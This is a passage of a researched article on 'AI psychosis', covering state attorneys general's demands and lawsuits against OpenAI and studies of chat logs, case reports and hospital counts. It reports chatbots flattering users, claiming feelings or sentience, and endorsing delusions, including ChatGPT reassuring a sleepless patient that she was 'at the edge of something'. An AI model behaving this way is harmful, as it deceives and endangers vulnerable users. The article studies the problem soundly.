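On 9 December 2025, 42 Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies demanding action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. The demands included testing for such outputs before release, recalling products the companies couldn't make safe, letting outsiders audit their models and keeping decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue.

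Their definition of "delusional" is much broader than a psychiatrist's. It covers any output that is false or likely to mislead, including output that makes the chatbot seem human, so an ordinary factual mistake would count.

These officials' footnotes cite articles by Hill, Jargon, and Hill and Freedman, as well as OpenAI's second post-mortem, but not Klee's article. The footnotes' cross-references are consistently off by two. After correcting for that, three of the seven chatbot remarks quoted as evidence appear to come from Hill and Freedman's article and one from Jargon's. The three from Hill and Freedman include ChatGPT's assurance to Brooks that it wasn't role-playing.

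Some signatories later sued OpenAI. Matthew Platkin, who helped lead the effort as New Jersey's attorney general, sued in March 2026, after leaving office, on behalf of a Pennsylvania woman with delusions, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state lawsuits, all filed on 14 October. Six of these nine states had signed the letter. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. Encouraging delusions is one of many alleged harms, along with giving bad medical advice and collecting children's data.

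California's courts have combined many of the private cases into a coordinated proceeding. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared on 1 December 2026, the families still did not know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

### What OpenAI changed

Au Yeung and colleagues write that wider public discussion of AI psychosis led companies to add safeguards. Klee was an early contributor to that discussion, but no source traces a particular change at OpenAI to his article.

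In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Brooks, and probably many of the people in Klee's article, had got into trouble in such conversations. In April 2026, responding to a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had fed a stalker's delusion, the company said in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* that it had kept improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world help.

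OpenAI took longer to withdraw GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then restored it after some paying subscribers said they needed more time and preferred its warmth. When it announced the final withdrawal, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that could be several hundred thousand people because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The model left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but outside developers could still use it in their own products. OpenAI said it was withdrawing the model because most people had moved to newer ones and these now offered more of the personality GPT-4o's users liked, and it didn't mention delusions.

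## Has later research borne the article out?

While GPT-4o was still available in ChatGPT, researchers began collecting conversations like those Klee had mostly heard about from users' partners. The logs support his account of what chatbots tell people. The evidence that such messages make anyone ill is much weaker, and the counts of cases are small and easy to misread.

### What the chatbots wrote

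*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Some answered a survey, others came through the Human Line support group, and a few had already told their stories to the press. Allan Brooks helped the researchers find participants.

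There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as a chatbot implying that it has feelings. They then used one of Google's Gemini models to score, from 0 to 10, how well each code fitted each message, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of seven or more counted as a match.

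By this measure, 21.2% of the chatbots' messages implied that they were sentient. In 37.5%, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation, such as by telling a user that his idea was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed at least once to have feelings or be sentient.

Several of the users resemble the people in Klee's article. One tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unify figures from various religions. Another started by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a fictional character. Four felt they had supernatural powers. But nine had pseudoscientific theories, about faster-than-light travel for instance, so a spiritual mission is only one theme of these conversations.

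The percentages don't measure how often these problems occur in ordinary ChatGPT use. The participants volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study also had no comparison group. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5. There were too few GPT-5 chats to compare the two models, though GPT-5 also flattered users and endorsed delusions.

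The coding was also rough. When the researchers checked 560 messages by hand, their agreement with Gemini was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.61 on a similar scale. Two of them also read all 133 messages that Gemini had marked as containing violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82. The 21.2% figure could therefore be off by several percentage points, but even half of it would be a lot of messages in which a chatbot claimed to be conscious.

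Klee suggested that users' sense of intimacy with the chatbot helped draw them in. In these logs, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, so affection from a chatbot may keep a lonely person talking, or someone who has already been talking to it for hours may start to talk about love.

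Experiments avoid the problem of who volunteers, because the researchers write the users' messages themselves. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave prompts with psychotic content to three versions of ChatGPT. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, though GPT-5 did better than the free product most people use. Psychiatric News quotes the researchers as saying that the rate would be "unacceptable in a clinical or public health context".

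*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a larger test from August 2026, in which researchers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users. Each of the 30 user profiles combined a vulnerability, such as psychosis or mania, with a purpose for the conversation. They found that chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thought within ten turns. A test that short can't show how a chatbot behaves in the long conversations that have caused the most concern, such as the 300 hours Brooks spent talking to ChatGPT.

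OpenAI's own results also suggest that the problem outlasted GPT-4o's time as the default model. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The October version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92% of them, but the August version, which had replaced GPT-4o, did so in 27%. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to provoke bad replies, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

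### Can a chatbot make someone ill?

Even if a chatbot tells a man that he is the messiah, that reply isn't enough to show that the chatbot harmed him. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical study of chat logs, sets out two explanations for the same kind of conversation. The user may propose a strange idea, become surer of it when the chatbot agrees, and return with a stranger one. Or his delusion might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot wrote. The paper also points out that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative to encouraging it, often doesn't work.

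A chatbot triggers a psychosis if the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. It amplifies one if the illness has already begun and the conversations make it worse. It colours one if the person would have been just as ill anyway, but with delusions about something else. Psychiatrists have known about colouring for a long time. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 work on patients whose delusions drew on the technology of the day. The patients believed in an "influencing machine" whose parts included invisible wires running to the bed.

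The case Pierre and colleagues reported from San Francisco shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took a prescription stimulant. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

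She spent another sleepless night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

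A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and this second delusion arose largely without its encouragement.

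Pierre and colleagues accept that the relapse supports a sceptical view that stimulants and lack of sleep caused her illness and her use of the chatbot was a coincidence. They also raise the possibility of a moral panic, or public alarm out of proportion to the danger. If everyone uses a new technology, it will turn up in people's delusions, and reporters may mistake this for a new disease.

Pierre and colleagues reply that ChatGPT did more than supply the delusion's subject. They concluded from the logs that it had helped to form the delusion. A patient may think that a television presenter is sending him messages, but the presenter doesn't answer him. ChatGPT answered Ms. A, used details she had given it and reassured her when she needed someone to doubt her. Their argument is good, but it doesn't show that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT, since she was already badly short of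 sleep when she first opened it.

In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, who worked on the same case report, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the episodes, not their cause, and heavy chatbot use may be an early sign too. A wife in Klee's stories who sees her husband up all night with ChatGPT could therefore be mistaking the first symptom of an illness for its cause. Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but he says nobody knows for sure.

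Other doctors were similarly cautious in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, treating the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. These single cases lack a reliable record of whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could help establish the order.

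### How common are the cases?

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, so they searched the centre's records. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 215,712 people received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classed 28 of them, or about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis.

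*Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Lishchuk, 2026), a Russian summary of the study, explains how the researchers arrived at the 28. They searched for words connected with AI and kept the 73 patients who had a psychotic disorder. In 28 of these, using a chatbot had apparently made the symptoms worse. Another 17 had used one harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, so AI may have been only a theme of their illness.

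Of the 28 people with AI psychosis, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18, been the focus of the delusion in six, and helped build up a harmful story over many exchanges in one. They judged that it had set off new symptoms in only three people, who had previously been healthy.

Yet 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. These findings fit together if the illness was already developing, undiagnosed, when the chatbot began to make it worse. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Westgate had made a similar point to Klee about the power of explanations. An undiagnosed illness would also fit Sharadin's guess about existing tendencies.

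The researchers note that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and connect this with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence because more than half of the study period fell after that date, far more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had started to hear about the problem. Only 15 of the 28 had used ChatGPT, according to Lishchuk's percentages. The study also covers a single medical centre, and nobody has validated its rating system for clinical use.

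In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues had already searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, explains that they looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found matching notes on 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The possible harm was worsened delusions in 11 cases, and in others it involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. But 32 patients had used a chatbot in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

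The Danish records end in June 2025, only weeks after Klee's article, so press coverage can't have prompted many of these notes. That makes them a better check on the article than some early research. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), for example, describes a paper whose 17 cases all came from news articles published between April and June of that year.

Neither search could find everyone, because a patient had to see a psychiatrist and mention the chatbot, and the psychiatrist had to write it down. Doctors in the Danish system don't routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research and had warned about chatbots and delusions in 2023, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He concedes that part of the increase over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff. The study doesn't establish that chatbots caused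 the harm.

John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, is less sure that the reported cases point to many more unseen ones. After reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients, but Harvard University (2026) reports that it never came. His experience is evidence against a large epidemic of people ill enough to need a hospital. It is weaker evidence about people like Kat's husband, because the coverage of Klee's article doesn't mention treatment at a clinic in any of the partners' stories.

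OpenAI can look for signs of illness in people who never see a doctor. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that this meant 560,000 people, given ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

OpenAI warned that looking for something so rare produces false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose that 0.02% of users show these signs and the detector finds them all, but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. It would report 0.07%, and five out of seven flagged users would not have the signs. OpenAI's actual estimate also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how many people the chatbot has harmed.

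| Source | People covered | What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt study, from Psychiatric News | 215,712 mental health patients over more than three years | Psychosis linked with chatbot use | 28 | 0.013% |
| Danish study, from Petrova | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients over almost three years | Any possible harm from chatbot use | 38 | 0.07% |
| Danish study, from Petrova | The same patients | Delusions that chatbot use may have worsened | 11 | 0.02% |
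| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | About 560,000 | 0.07% |

The two 0.07% figures match only by coincidence. One is a share of psychiatric patients, who are more likely than most people to develop delusions but may never have used a chatbot, while the other is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom aren't psychiatric patients. Applying the hospital rates to ChatGPT's users would therefore give a meaningless number, and nobody yet has a sound estimate of how many people have had experiences like those in Klee's article.

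### Delusions or psychosis?

Researchers also disagree about what to call the problem. Klee preferred "delusions" on a psychiatrist's advice, and Moore and colleagues chose "AI delusions" for a similar reason. A delusion is a single symptom, whereas "psychosis" suggests a diagnosis. Moore's team had chat logs but mostly no medical records, so they could recognise a delusional statement more easily than an illness.

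Sarma objects to putting "AI" directly in front of "psychosis" because that implies the AI caused it. He and Pierre write "AI-associated psychosis" instead. That term fits Ms. A, who arrived at hospital with racing, disorganised thoughts as well as delusions, but applying it to the teacher's partner would be a guess. "AI psychosis" is still the popular label, though the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) keeps it in quotation marks.

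Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a formal diagnosis would help doctors recognise the problem. It would probably also improve case counts, since doctors would have a reason to ask about chatbots and a standard way to record the answer.

But the evidence for a distinct illness is thin. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term and argues that existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Ms. A's doctors could already explain her symptoms as brief psychotic disorder or manic psychosis. At Vanderbilt, the patients with AI psychosis were younger than the comparison patients but didn't differ significantly in past psychiatric hospital stays, prescriptions or suicide attempts. With only 28 patients, the study could easily have missed a difference, but so far the findings look more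 like a familiar illness with a new influence on it than a distinct one.

If so, asking about chatbots in every psychiatric assessment would bring most of the benefits of a new diagnosis. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire modelled partly on gambling questionnaires. It covers whether people have tried and failed to stop using the chatbot, prefer it to their family and friends, and believe it is conscious. A doctor could use the answers without first deciding whether the chatbot had caused anything.

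A psychiatric label may not fit some of Klee's cases. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, distinguishes people with outright delusions from those who report a "spiritual awakening", which doctors don't recognise as a mental illness but can still be destabilising. The woman who gave readings with the help of "ChatGPT Jesus" may belong in the second group, though her husband still had reason to worry about her.
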